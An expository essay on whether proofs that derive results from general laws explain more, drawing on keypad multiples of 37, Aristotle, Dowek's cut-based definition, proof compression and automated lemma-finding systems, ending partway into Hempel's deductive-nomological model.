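# Explanation as generalisation: why proofs that expose general laws explain more

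## What is the difference between proving a statement and explaining it?

A mathematical proof establishes a statement through a chain of reasoning from axioms. Many mathematicians and philosophers think that some proofs also explain the statement by showing why it is true, while others only establish that it is true. The mathematician Barry Mazur (2017), in *On the word “because” in mathematics, and elsewhere*, describes understanding a proof thoroughly and still wanting to know why the result holds. Mathematicians also keep publishing new proofs of theorems that nobody doubts. The number theorist Fernando Gouvêa, quoted in D’Alessandro’s *Explanation in Mathematics*, infers that they must be seeking understanding, since the truth of the theorem is already settled.

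One old view is that proofs that fail to explain a statement lack generality. On this view, an explanation derives the particular case from a general law, and it explains more when the law is more general.

The *explanandum* is the statement or fact that needs explaining. A *universal statement* is a statement that something holds of every object of some kind ("for all x, A(x)"), for example that every multiple of 4 is even. A *brute-force proof* of a universal statement checks every case separately, which is possible only if there are finitely many cases. A *generic proof* covers all the cases at once by reasoning about an arbitrary object of the kind. For example, any multiple of 4 is 4k for some whole number k, and 4k is twice 2k, so it is even. *Specialisation* is the step from a universal statement to one of its instances, such as from "every multiple of 4 is even" to "12 is even".

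A *law* is a general truth that supports claims about what would happen in other cases. Not every general truth does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008) illustrates the difference with two examples. Every cube of gold is smaller than a cubic mile, and so is every cube of uranium-235. The first truth is an accident, since it holds only because nobody has ever piled up that much gold. The second is a law, or follows from laws, because a lump of uranium-235 would explode long before it reached that size.

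### Thirty-seven on the keypad

In December 1986 the *Mathematical Gazette*, a British journal, printed a curiosity about calculator keypads with 7 8 9 in the top row, 4 5 6 in the middle and 1 2 3 at the bottom. If you type the three digits of any row, column or main diagonal in order, starting from either end, and then type them backwards, the six-digit result is always a multiple of 37. Philosophers now call these results calculator numbers, and the statement about them the calculator-number theorem.

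There are eight lines and two directions, hence sixteen calculator numbers, and a brute-force proof is a matter of sixteen divisions:

| Line | Number | Divided by 37 | From the other end | Divided by 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom row | 123321 | 3,333 | 321123 | 8,679 |
| Middle row | 456654 | 12,342 | 654456 | 17,688 |
| Top row | 789987 | 21,351 | 987789 | 26,697 |
| Left column | 147741 | 3,993 | 741147 | 20,031 |
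| Middle column | 258852 | 6,996 | 852258 | 23,034 |
| Right column | 369963 | 9,999 | 963369 | 26,037 |
| Diagonal 1, 5, 9 | 159951 | 4,323 | 951159 | 25,707 |
| Diagonal 3, 5, 7 | 357753 | 9,669 | 753357 | 20,361 |

Every quotient is a whole number, so the theorem is true and the proof is valid. But someone who has done all sixteen divisions still doesn't know where the 37 comes from. It might be related to the layout of keypads or to decimal notation, or it might be luck.

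Eric Nummela, in *No coincidence*, a letter to the same journal, gave a proof of another sort. On the keypad, one key to the right adds 1 and one key up adds 3. Any straight line across the pad therefore rises or falls by the same amount at each step: 1 along a row, 3 along a column, 4 or 2 along a diagonal. So the three digits always have the form a, a + d, a + 2d, with d negative if they are falling. Written forwards and then backwards, they make the number

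100,000a + 10,000(a + d) + 1,000(a + 2d) + 100(a + 2d) + 10(a + d) + a.

Collecting the terms in a and the terms in d gives

111,111a + 12,210d = 1,221(91a + 10d).

Since 1,221 = 3 × 11 × 37, the number is a multiple of 37 whatever a and d are. It is also a multiple of 3 and 11, which would be hard to guess from the table. We can specialise the formula to a particular case by substituting values for a and d. For example, a = 4 and d = 1 give 1,221 × 374 = 456654.

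The algebra uses only the equal steps between the digits, so the result also holds for digits that do not form a line on the keypad. For example, 2, 3, 4 is not a keypad line, yet 234432 is 37 × 6,336. The same is true of 1, 3, 5 and of 5, 6, 7. Among the digits 1 to 9, there are sixteen rising or falling runs with equal steps that are not keypad lines, as many as there are calculator numbers. Nummela states the result for any three integers in arithmetic progression, so it also covers 10, 11 and 12, which are not digits. The equal steps cannot be dropped, however, since the digits 1, 2, 4 give 124421, which leaves a remainder of 27 when divided by 37.

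Strictly, the table proves a statement about only sixteen numbers, while the algebra proves a general statement about all arithmetic progressions, from which the result for the sixteen follows. Mazur suspects that different proofs of "the same" theorem often prove different statements that each imply it.

Wilhelm, in *Comparing Mathematical Explanations*, uses the calculator numbers as a model case of one proof explaining more than another, and thinks the same lesson applies to brute-force proofs in general. D'Alessandro gives the reason with an example from outside mathematics. Someone who asks why metals conduct electricity wants to know what metals have in common, and a list saying that gold, silver and copper each conduct doesn't answer the question. The complaint about proofs by cases, in a passage D'Alessandro quotes from the philosopher Mark Colyvan, is that they can give a different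 reason for each case, so that the theorem seems to hold by accident.

A sceptic might reply that "explains" here only means "satisfies", and that people differ in what satisfies them. Mazur partly agrees, treating an explanation as a satisfactory answer to a why-question and asking whom it must satisfy. Wilhelm instead treats "at least as explanatory as" as an objective relation between proofs, which people's judgements may track well or badly. The calculator example gives Wilhelm's view some support, because the algebra covers 234432 and the table does not, whatever anyone feels on reading them. That doesn't settle whether this difference makes the algebra explanatory. The algebra also leaves something unexplained. It traces the 37 to the fact that 1,221 is 11 × 111 and 111 is 3 × 37, but anyone who then asked why 111 is a multiple of 37 would probably get no answer beyond the multiplication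 itself.

### Aristotle on the fact and the reason

In the fourth century BC, Aristotle's *Posterior Analytics* distinguished demonstrations of the fact from demonstrations of the "reasoned fact", or "the reason why" in Jonathan Barnes's translation. Both are valid arguments from true premises, but only the second kind starts from the cause.

The standard example, from chapter 13 of the first book, concerns the planets, which unlike the stars do not twinkle. An astronomer might argue that whatever does not twinkle is near, that the planets do not twinkle, and that the planets are therefore near. This demonstrates the fact that the planets are near but does not give the reason, since their failure to twinkle does not make them near. The reversed argument starts from the premises that whatever is near does not twinkle and that the planets are near, and concludes that the planets do not twinkle.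 This argument explains its conclusion, because the premises contain the cause of the planets' steady light.

Both of these arguments use a universal premise, and neither premise is more general than the other. The difference is that one argues from effect to cause and the other from cause to effect. So Aristotle's distinction alone does not support the idea that generality explains. In the same chapter, he also warns against explanations that are too broad. He thinks "because it is not an animal" is a poor answer to why a wall does not breathe, since some animals do not breathe either. He compares it with Anacharsis's far-fetched explanation that the Scythians have no flute-players because they have no vines.

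The real source of the generality thesis is a little earlier, in chapters 4 and 5. Suppose someone proves that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles (180 degrees), but does so separately for equilateral, isosceles and scalene triangles (those with no equal sides). Aristotle says that this person does not yet know the property of triangles as such, except in a sophistical way, even though the three proofs cover every triangle. The separate proofs don't show that an isosceles triangle has this angle sum because it is a triangle, and not because two of its sides are equal.

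Aristotle also discusses the rule that if a is to b as c is to d, then a is to c as b is to d. Mathematicians used to prove it separately for numbers, lines, solids and durations, because they had no single name for what these have in common. By Aristotle's time they had one proof for all four.

Aristotle tests how general a proof should be by removing features of the object until the property disappears. The angles of a bronze isosceles triangle add up to two right angles, and this stays true without the bronze or the equal sides. It no longer holds for figures in general, since a square is a figure and its angles add up to four right angles. The property therefore belongs primarily to triangles, and a demonstration in the full sense has to be about triangles.

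The calculator theorem does well on this test. Write the digits as x, y, z, and divide the number xyzzyx by 37. The remainder is the same as that of 27(x + z − 2y) + 74y. Since 74 is twice 37, the 74y doesn't affect the remainder, and since 27 and 37 have no common factor, the number is a multiple of 37 only if x + z − 2y is too. For single digits, x + z − 2y lies between −18 and 18, so it must be zero, which means the steps between the digits are equal. The right subject for the theorem is therefore "three digits with equal steps", since "line on the keypad" leaves out some cases where the theorem holds and "any three digits" includes some where it fails.

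So Aristotle wants a proof to cover the widest class to which the property belongs, but no wider, since it would then be a proof of something false. This is a weaker claim than that more general proofs always explain more, though within this limit he does rank the wider proof above the narrower. In chapter 24 he considers the objection that someone who has learned that Coriscus, a particular man, is musical knows more about Coriscus than someone who has learned only that human beings are musical. He replies that if a property belongs to the isosceles triangle because it is a triangle, then whoever knows that triangles have the property knows the connection as it really is. He adds that why-questions stop at the right level of generality. The exterior angles of an isosceles triangle add up to four right angles because it is a triangle, and triangles have this property because they are straight-sided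 figures, at which point there is nothing further to ask. Aristotle admits that some of his arguments in this chapter are only dialectical. The one he thinks clearest is that a person who knows the property of all triangles already knows it, potentially, of the isosceles, while the reverse does not hold.

### The trouble with Euclid's extra angle

Euclid's proof of the triangle's angle sum became the test case for whether geometry gives causes. Euclid extends one side of the triangle, which creates an exterior angle, and draws a line through that corner parallel to the opposite side. The parallel splits the exterior angle into two parts that match the triangle's two other angles, so all three make a straight line. In the fifth century AD, the philosopher Proclus objected that a triangle has this angle sum even if nobody extends its side. In his terms, the exterior angle is a sign of the truth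 and cannot be its cause. *The Commentaries of Proclus on the First Book of Euclid’s Elements* also records an older, Pythagorean proof that doesn't use the exterior angle. In that proof, a line through the top corner parallel to the base forms angles equal to the two base angles on either side of the top angle. This line is not part of the triangle either, so the Pythagorean proof may not escape the objection.

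Proclus's commentary was first printed in 1533. De Jesus (2019), in *Causalidade e matemática no início da Modernidade*, describes how Alessandro Piccolomini used it in 1547 to argue that Euclid's proofs are not causal, because the exterior angle is not part of the definition of a triangle or of the property being proved. Piccolomini still considered mathematics certain, but according to Omodeo and Renn (2019), in *Epistemology*, he attributed this certainty entirely to its subject matter, quantity, rather than to the force of its demonstrations. Francesco Barozzi and Pietro Catena published replies in the 1560s, and the Jesuits Benito Pereira and Christopher Clavius took opposite sides. Mancosu, in *Aristotelian logic and Euclidean mathematics*, traces the dispute as far as England and Poland and into the 1670s.

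Euclid's proof is about an arbitrary triangle and doesn't go through the kinds of triangle one by one, so it avoids the fault that Aristotle found in the proof by kinds. If Proclus was right to doubt that Euclid's proof gives the reason for the theorem, then a proof can be fully general and still not give the reason.

### The thesis

All of this concerns explanation within mathematics, where both the explanation and the fact it explains are mathematical. Mathematics also helps to explain physical facts. In Aristotle's example, the physician knows that circular wounds heal slowly and the geometer knows why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives newer examples: nobody can share 23 strawberries equally among three friends, because 3 does not divide 23, and some cicadas may have life cycles of 13 or 17 years because cycles of prime length help them avoid predators and competitors. Philosophers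 disagree about whether the mathematics in such cases is itself explanatory or only represents the physical facts that are. What follows is mainly about explanation within mathematics, partly because that dispute does not arise there.

The thesis to be tested is that explaining a statement means deriving it as a special case of a general law, and that a more general law gives a better explanation. This sets three requirements for an explanation. First, it must derive the statement from a more general one. Multiplying 37 by 3,333 proves that 123321 is a multiple of 37, but provides no general statement. Second, the proof of the general statement must not go through the cases one by one, as the table of sixteen divisions does. Dowek (2023), in *Explanation*, turns these two requirements into a formal definition. Third, the general statement must be a law, which the philosopher Carl Hempel also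 required of explanations in science. Every gold cube is smaller than a cubic mile, so the gold cube in a jeweller's window is too, but this general truth is not a law and hardly explains why the cube is small.

The condition about laws is the hardest to apply to mathematics, because no theorem could have been false, and so nothing in mathematics is an accident in the way the size of gold cubes is. Aristotle held that there is no demonstration of chance conjunctions, such as lightning striking while someone is out walking. The closest mathematical equivalent is perhaps a regularity whose instances hold for unrelated reasons. The multiples of 37 look like such a regularity to someone who has only the table.

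## How can the generality of a proof be defined exactly?

Dowek arrives at a definition of explanation by comparing two multiplications:

7678 × 3706 = 28454668

12345679 × 36 = 444444444

Long multiplication proves both. It is hard to imagine what an explanation of the first would look like, since the factors are random numbers and the product looks random too. The second seems to require an explanation, because the digits of 12345679 go up in order with the 8 missing, and the product consists entirely of 4s. To someone who works it out by hand, adding 74074074 to 370370370, the row of 4s looks like luck.

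It stops looking like luck if we write 36 as 9 × 4. Since 12345679 × 9 = 111111111 (nine ones), multiplying both sides by 4 gives nine 4s. The same step works for any digit n from 1 to 9:

12345679 × 9 × n = 111111111 × n

The product 12345679 × 63 is a row of nine 7s. Lewis Carroll used this as a trick at children's parties. He asked a child for a favourite digit, multiplied it by 9 in his head, and had the child multiply 12345679 by the result. The proof is generic because it multiplies both sides of 12345679 × 9 = 111111111 by n, whichever digit n is. A brute-force proof would also be possible, since there are only nine digits to check.

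To explain the row of ones, Dowek works backwards and divides 111111111 by 9 using long division. After n digits, the remainder is n. Bringing down the next 1 gives 10n + 1, which equals 9n + (n + 1), so the next digit of the answer is n and the next remainder is n + 1. The digits of the answer therefore count up from 0. At the ninth digit, the number to divide is 81. The pattern would give 8 with a remainder of 9, but 81 is exactly 9 × 9, so the answer ends in 9 instead.

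The only fact about ten that this argument uses is that 9 is one less than ten. In any base b, dividing a row of b − 1 ones by b − 1 gives the digits in order with b − 2 missing. In base 5, for example, 124 × 4 = 1111, which in ordinary notation is 39 × 4 = 156. In base 20, with the letters a to j for the digits ten to nineteen, 123456789abcdefghj × j is a row of nineteen ones, and the missing digit is i. As a formula:

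(1 + Σ (b − 2 − i)bⁱ) × (b − 1) = Σ bⁱ, where both sums run from i = 0 to b − 2.

If we multiply out the left side, each power bʲ gets the coefficient (b − 1 − j) − (b − 2 − j) = 1, so the result is the row of ones.

Dowek concludes that the more general the intermediate statement, the more explanatory the proof. Generalising to other bases supports this by showing that the 9 and the missing 8 matter because they are the largest and second-largest digits. Dowek also generalises to longer strings of ones. After the ninth digit the remainder returns to 0, so the division can start again, and a string of eighteen ones divided by 9 gives 012345679012345679. This makes the law more general, but it doesn't seem to make the nine-digit case any clearer.

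### Proving a law and then applying it

Dowek's definition follows from the example. Explaining a statement means proving a universal statement generically and then specialising it to the statement being explained. Proof theorists, the logicians who study proofs as mathematical objects, already had a name for proofs of this form.

Two rules govern "for all" in a standard system of formal proof. The introduction rule allows the step from A(x) to "for all x, A(x)", provided that x is arbitrary, meaning that none of the assumptions in force mention it. The elimination rule allows the step from "for all x, A(x)" to A(t), where t is any particular object. If one comes directly after the other, the proof looks like this, with π(x) standing for the reasoning about x:

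```
       π(x)
       A(x)
  ---------------   introduction
  for all x, A(x)
  ---------------   elimination
       A(t)
```

This is a cut on the universal quantifier, and under Dowek's definition an explanation is a proof of this form. To remove the cut, we replace x with t throughout π(x). The result, π(t), proves A(t) directly, without mentioning any other case. In the 1930s the logician Gerhard Gentzen proved that every provable statement has a proof without cuts. His cut rule is broader than Dowek's and covers any lemma that a proof establishes and then uses, universal or not.

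Dowek holds that removing the cut loses the generality of the argument. For the row of 4s, the proof with the cut multiplies both sides by any digit n, then lets n be 4. Removing the cut leaves a proof that multiplies both sides by 4 directly and doesn't state a law. Most readers would probably find this proof just as enlightening, though, because they can see that the argument doesn't depend on the digit being 4.

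In *Automatically Generalizing Proofs and Statements*, Gandhi, Tadipatri and Gowers present a program that can take a proof about a particular number and return a more general theorem with its proof. It works in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. Given a proof that √17 is irrational, the program detects that the only fact about 17 the proof uses is that it is prime, and returns a proof that √p is irrational for every prime p. Given a proof that √17 + 17 is irrational, it detects that the two 17s play different roles in the proof, and returns the result for √p + n, where p is any prime and n any natural number. In these cases the generality was already in the original proof but unstated. So it may be better to ask whether a proof would still work for other cases than whether it contains a cut.

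### What it costs to do without lemmas

Removing cuts can make proofs exponentially longer. If the only rule is that you can get from any step of a staircase to the next, then proving without lemmas that you can get from the ground to step 1,024 takes 1,024 applications of the rule. With lemmas, you first apply the rule twice to prove that you can get two steps up from any step. You then apply that lemma twice to prove that you can get four steps up. After ten doublings you have a lemma about 1,024 steps, which you apply once, from the ground, for a total of 21 applications. *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (Hetzl, Leitsch and colleagues, 2014) uses an example of this form, in which the proof with lemmas takes a number of steps proportional to n and every proof without them takes at least 2ⁿ. The lemmas have to be universal, because each doubling applies the previous lemma from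 two different steps.

The gap can be much larger. *Making proofs without Modus Ponens* gives an example that doesn't need "for all", the principle that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes. The length of its proof grows as a power of n with cuts and exponentially without them. For proofs that do use "for all" and "there exists", Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov showed around 1980 that the growth can exceed any fixed tower of exponentials. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) recalls an inference from the philosopher George Boolos's *Don't eliminate cut* (1984) whose proof fits on a few pages with lemmas but would not fit in the physical universe without them. Purely universal lemmas, like those about the staircase, can shorten a proof at most exponentially. According to *The problem of Pi_2-cut-introduction* (2016), lemmas of the form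 "for every x there is a y" allow larger reductions.

This seems to favour Dowek, since nobody could follow the longer proofs. But Dowek's own example proves the law about n and uses it only once, so removing the cut makes the proof a little shorter. Aryal calls a cut *linear* if the proof uses its lemma once, *dead* if the proof never uses it, and *shared* if the proof uses it several times. Only shared cuts can shorten a proof. In mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, written by hundreds of people, 74% of the cuts are linear, so any benefit they bring must be something other than shorter proofs.

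Aryal also measured how fully proofs use lemmas to avoid repetition. If an argument occurs several times in a proof, it is often shorter to prove it once as a lemma and reuse it. Across 143,000 proofs, mathlib achieves 73% of the shortening available in this way. Across 26,000 proofs from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics, the figure is 31%. Some of the difference comes from automated commands that write long repetitive passages into a proof. Among proofs that don't use these commands, the figures are 86% for mathlib and 55% for OpenAI's library. Lemmas also lengthen the AI-written proofs more often, since 40% of them would be shorter without their lemmas, compared with 13% in mathlib.

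This measures repetition, while Dowek's definition is about generality. As Aryal points out, the measure counts two pieces of a proof as the same only if they are identical, so it misses a general lemma that covers several different instances. Reusing repeated pieces could halve the length of only 2.1% of mathlib's proofs, and this limitation may be partly why the savings look so small.

The savings look very different when measured across a whole library. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) took definitions and theorems in mathlib and expanded every reference until only primitive symbols were left. The expanded length grows exponentially with the number of layers of references, while the length as written stays about the same. They argue that this compressibility distinguishes the mathematics people value from the many other valid deductions. A law that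 a proof uses once may be used hundreds of times elsewhere, and a measure applied to one proof at a time does not count those other uses.

### Two cases or forty-three

Some proofs fall between fully generic and fully brute-force. Dowek's example is a proof that no whole number has the square 1800. Since 42² = 1764 and 43² = 1849, the squares of numbers up to 42 are too small and the squares of numbers from 43 upwards are too large. Both cases rely on the general fact that larger numbers have larger squares.

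You could also deal with the smaller numbers by squaring each of the forty-three from 0 to 42. Dowek says the proof is then no longer explanatory, although it proves the same statement. Dowek doesn't set a limit on the number of cases, but thinks a proof with 12 cases explains less than one with 2 and more than one with 1,482, the number in the computer proof of the four-colour theorem. Similarly, no exact border separates microscopic from macroscopic objects, although a quark clearly belongs to the first group and a whale to the second.

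Strictly, the proof with two cases isn't a cut, because the statement that no whole number has the square 1800 is already universal and the proof doesn't specialise anything. In such cases Dowek seems to need only the first half of the definition, the generic proof. But the rest is easy to supply. For any whole number k, no square lies strictly between k² and (k + 1)², because there is no whole number between k and k + 1. Setting k = 42 then shows that neither 1800 nor any other whole number from 1765 to 1848 is a square.

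The brute-force approach also generalises, but less helpfully. In any polynomial equation in one unknown, the term with the highest power outweighs all the others above a certain limit, so only the numbers up to that limit need checking. Dowek's formula gives a limit of 3,600 for x² = 1800, which means checking 3,601 numbers. This method works for every such equation, but Dowek says that it always produces proofs that don't explain. So a very general method can give very unexplanatory proofs. The method even applies a general theorem, the one about the limit, to the specific equation. But the theorem only provides a list of numbers to check, and the fact that they all fail is not an instance of any law.

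### Algorithms, inputs and tomorrow's weather

Dowek then widens the definition, using an interpretation of logic that goes back to L. E. J. Brouwer, Arend Heyting and Andrey Kolmogorov. On this interpretation, a proof of "for all x, A(x)" is an algorithm that turns any object t into a proof of A(t), so a cut consists of an algorithm and an input. Dowek therefore proposes that an explanation in general is an algorithm paired with an input, such that running the algorithm on the input produces a proof of the explanandum.

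This brings the definition closer to everyday explanations. Suppose the postman delivers a book today. The book proves that a book has arrived but doesn't explain why. The explanation is that someone ordered it from a bookshop yesterday. Here the bookshop is the algorithm, since it turns orders into deliveries, and the order is the input.

The wider definition includes too much, as Dowek points out with a forecast of 19°C for Tokyo tomorrow. A weather model is an algorithm that takes sensor data as input. Its calculation proves that the temperature will be 19°C, at least in the simplified world that the model's equations describe. By this definition, the model and the data together should explain the forecast, but they don't explain why it will be 19°C and not 18°C.

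Dowek thinks the program is too large and slow for anyone to follow. So the definition should also require the program to be short and fast. The shorter and faster it is, the deeper the explanation. Dowek contrasts the model with the rule of thumb that rain in Paris is often followed by rain in Strasbourg the next day, because the wind is mostly from the west. If the rule were reliable, it would explain the weather in Strasbourg, even though the large model makes better forecasts.

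Explanations can now be measured by their range of inputs, the length of the program and its running time. These measures can conflict, since the law for all bases covers more cases than the law for base ten but takes longer to write down. Dowek doesn't say how to weigh one against another.

Dowek does suggest a threshold, based on Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given text. A very short program can print a million 4s, so their complexity is low, while a million random digits almost certainly need a program about as long as the digits themselves. By this threshold, an algorithm and an input count as an explanation if together they are shorter than the statement they explain.

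Taken literally, the threshold rules out Dowek's main example. The statement 12345679×36=444444444 has 21 characters. The general equation, 12345679×9×n=111111111×n, has 24, and the program must also produce a proof of it. Program length also depends on the programming language. For any two languages, the difference stays below a fixed number of characters, which hardly matters for long texts but could decide the result for a text of 21. The threshold works better for longer versions of the example. With nine hundred 4s in the product, the statement has about 1,800 characters, and a program of a few lines could prove it.

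A more serious problem is that long random multiplications pass the threshold too. Two random thousand-digit numbers have a product of about two thousand digits, so the whole statement has about four thousand. The input, the two factors, has two thousand digits, and the ordinary method of multiplication adds only a few lines. The method and the factors together are therefore much shorter than the statement, so they count as an explanation of it. But Dowek saw nothing to explain in statements of this sort. Requiring speed rules out this case if the calculation is done by hand, since it takes a million one-digit multiplications. It doesn't rule out 7678 × 3706, which takes sixteen, the same as 12345679 × 36.

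Dowek could reply that the pattern in the product, whose digits are all 4s, is what needs explaining, and that 28454668 has no pattern. That seems right, and it suggests a different use for Kolmogorov complexity. If a result has a much shorter description than most results of its length, there is probably something to explain, though this doesn't settle whether a particular proof explains it.

### Empty generalisations

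The definition also has a loophole that gives every provable statement an explanation. Any proof of a statement A, however tedious, also proves "for all x, A", where x is a number variable that doesn't appear in A or its proof. Specialising to x = 0 gives A again. In form, this is a universal statement with a generic proof, followed by a specialisation, so adding a dummy variable turns any proof into a cut.

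We could require that the statement really depend on x. But that lets in the following law:

For all x, if x = 3706, then 7678 × x = 28454668.

The proof takes an arbitrary x, assumes that it equals 3706, and does the multiplication. For every other x, the statement is true only because the condition fails. Such laws also arise by accident. The usual proof that √2 is irrational uses the fact that every odd number has the form 2r − 1. Gandhi and colleagues point out that a naive program would turn this proof into the theorem that √n is irrational for every n > 1 such that all numbers that are not multiples of n have the form nr − 1. The theorem is true, but 2 is the only n that meets the condition, and they deny that the theorem is a generalisation.

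So we might require that the law apply to more than one object. That is still too weak:

For all x, 7678 × (3706 + x) = 28454668 + 7678x.

This law gives a different equation for each number x, and its proof is generic. We multiply out the bracket, calculate 7678 × 3706, and leave 7678x as it is. Setting x = 0 gives the original multiplication, but deriving it this way doesn't help anyone understand it better.

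Dowek's condition on size doesn't reliably exclude these cases, because the problem with a dummy variable is unrelated to length. The condition does exclude a program that ignores its input and prints a stored proof of A, since the proof includes A and so the program is longer than A. But a program that ignores its input can instead compute the proof by multiplying two stored factors of a thousand digits each. That program is about half as long as the statement it proves, so it meets the condition.

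A more promising restriction would be that the proof of the general law must not prove the fact to be explained along the way. This would rule out all three attempts to "explain" 7678 × 3706 (by a dummy variable, by the condition x = 3706 and by adding x). In each, the proof of the law includes the multiplication itself, so specialising the law only gives back what the proof has already established.

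This gives the right results for Dowek's good examples. The proof of the law about n starts from 12345679 × 9 = 111111111 and never computes the case n = 4, so it can explain the row of 4s. It cannot explain the row of 1s, because that is the case n = 1, which the proof computes first. Dowek also says that the row of 1s still needs explaining. The law for all bases can explain it, since its proof does not use the base-ten case.

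Even this restriction is easy to get round. We can start from a neighbouring product, 7678 × 3707 = 28462346, and infer that 7678 × (3707 + x) = 28462346 + 7678x for all x. Setting x = −1 gives 7678 × 3706 = 28454668, a product that the proof of the law never mentioned. This argument has the same form as Dowek's explanation of the row of 4s, which also calculates one case, extends it to all cases by a generic step and then picks out another. It is hard to see how any condition on the form of a proof could accept one and reject the other. The difference seems to be that only the law about n accounts for a pattern that anyone had noticed. The requirement that the general statement be a law was supposed to exclude such cases, but Dowek's definition omits it.

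### Finding the general statement by machine

To explain a result in Dowek's sense, someone has to find a general statement. For the row of 4s, Dowek describes the first step as noticing that 36 and 444444444 are both multiples of 4, and guessing that other digits might work too. Researchers have been trying to automate such steps since at least 1970, when Gordon Plotkin and John Reynolds introduced *anti-unification*, a procedure that finds the most specific pattern that fits two expressions. For example, it generalises 0 × 0 and 2 × 2 to x × x.

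The result of anti-unification depends heavily on how the expressions are written. If we give it 12345679 × 36 = 444444444 and 12345679 × 63 = 777777777, it returns 12345679 × x = y, which is useless because it doesn't connect x with y. If we first rewrite the two statements as 12345679 × 9 × 4 = 111111111 × 4 and 12345679 × 9 × 7 = 111111111 × 7, it returns exactly the law about n. The hard part is the rewriting, which Burghardt (2014), in *E-Generalization Using Grammars*, automates by searching through all the ways of writing an expression that follow from given equations. For example, the method can rewrite 0 and 4, which have no visible pattern in common, as 0 × 0 and 2 × 2 to show that both are squares. It also finds less meaningful patterns, such as x + y × z, so something still has to pick out the good ones. One use Burghardt describes is suggesting lemmas for proofs by induction.

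Hetzl and colleagues start from a finished proof without cuts and work out which lemmas it could have used. Their algorithm lists all the cases in which the proof applies its general assumptions, then searches for a compact description of the list. For a staircase of eight steps, the proof applies the rule at steps 0 to 7. These numbers can be described as "0 or 1, plus 0 or 2, plus 0 or 4", much as in binary notation. The algorithm then constructs matching lemmas, in this case that one can always go up two steps and that one can always go up four, and writes a new proof with them. Hetzl and colleagues proved that this makes staircase proofs exponentially shorter. In a small demonstration with nine steps, the program found 693 possible descriptions. The method produces only universal lemmas.

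Several projects in 2026 use compression to decide which lemmas are worth having. *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures (Extended Version)* (2026) searches a large set of proofs for pieces that occur in many of them, and ranks each piece by how much longer the whole set would become if every proof that uses it had to write it out in full. *Proof-Refactor* (2026) describes an AI agent that takes machine-written Lean proofs of competition problems, generalises fragments of them into reusable lemmas, and rewrites the proofs to use them. *Proof-Refactor* reports the clearest gains in the statements of the lemmas, the structure of the proofs, the reuse of existing mathematics and readability.

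The most detailed results come from *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026). An earlier system, LEGO-Prover, collected lemmas as it solved problems, but a later analysis found no clear evidence that it reused them. DreamProver builds its library of lemmas in two alternating phases. In the "wake" phase, a language model tries to prove theorems from a training set, breaking hard ones into smaller intermediate theorems. In the "sleep" phase, the system groups these by meaning, and the model proposes more general lemmas that could help prove the theorems in each group. The system keeps only the lemmas it can prove, and when the library is full it drops the ones it uses least. Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested the finished libraries on new problems, comparing DreamProver with Hilbert, a system that also breaks theorems into parts but doesn't keep lemmas from one problem to the next. Both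 systems used the language model GPT-5.3-Codex.

| Field | Solved by Hilbert | Solved by DreamProver | Lemmas in the library | Lemmas used on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | 89 | 104 | 41 | 35 |
| Number theory | 16 | 37 | 75 | 29 |
| Combinatorics | 17 | 26 | 39 | 19 |

DreamProver's proofs were also about half as long as Hilbert's. Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered for the inequality problems. The full system solved 104 of them. With a single round of learning instead of repeated cycles, it solved 76. When they also removed the grouping, so that the library filled up with separate, narrow lemmas, it solved 53, which was no better than the 55 it solved with no library. The benefit therefore came from lemmas that the system had generalised and selected.

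This is good evidence that general lemmas help to prove new theorems, but weaker evidence that they explain those theorems. Zhang and colleagues judged the quality of the proofs by their length, and nobody tested whether readers understood the theorems better. They also report that DreamProver's lemmas are typically well-known theorems rather than new laws.

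## Does a general law explain its instances, or do the instances explain the law?

Dowek's definition requires a general statement with a generic proof, but not a law. The requirement for laws comes from the philosophy of science. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) held in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* that to explain a fact is to deduce it from laws and particular conditions. Philosophers call this the *deductive-nomological model*, from *nomos*, Greek for "law".

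One of their examples is a mercury thermometer. When someone plunges it into hot water, the mercury first drops and then rises fast. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves the mercury more room. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass. The particular conditions are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury and that it is in hot water. The laws concern how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Together, the conditions and the laws entail that the mercury will drop and then rise.

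Valentino and Freitas (2022), in *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language*, set out a simpler example of Hempel's as an argument. In slightly different words:

- Condition: Someone put a cool sample of mercury in hot water.
- Condition: Mercury is a metal.
- Law: All metals expand when heated.
- Conclusion: The sample of mercury expanded.

Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for a sound explanation. The statement to be explained must follow logically from the premises. The premises must include laws, and the deduction must need them. The premises must be testable, at least in principle, by observation or experiment. Finally, they must be true. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only that the evidence strongly support the premises, but then an explanation could stop being correct when new evidence arrived, whereas we would normally say that it had never been correct.

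The same model applies when we explain laws. Galileo's law of falling bodies follows from Newton's laws of motion and gravitation, together with the mass and radius of the Earth. Hempel and Oppenheim state the generality thesis for physics, that we explain a regularity by bringing it under a more comprehensive one. Pure mathematics doesn't meet the condition about empirical content, but the other three conditions carry over easily.

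Hempel and Oppenheim require laws because laws allow prediction. On their view, explanations and predictions have the same logical form, and differ only in whether we already know the outcome when we give the argument. "The car turned over because a tyre burst" is an incomplete explanation, since nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone. They also think that pointing out a resemblance or an identity is not enough. The economist W. S. Jevons thought that we explain shooting stars by identifying them with pieces of a comet. Hempel and Oppenheim reply that this explains nothing unless we also assume the laws by which friction produces heat and light.

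### Telling laws from accidents

Even if every apple in a basket is red, that fact doesn't explain why the one you picked out is red. So Hempel and Oppenheim need a way to tell laws from other general truths.

They are willing to count some statements about a limited number of things as *derivative* laws, such as the statement that all sixteen ice cubes in a certain freezing tray are colder than 10°C. It qualifies because it follows from wider laws, whereas the statement about the apples doesn't. The calculator-number theorem is also about sixteen things, and it follows from the wider theorem about digits with equal steps.

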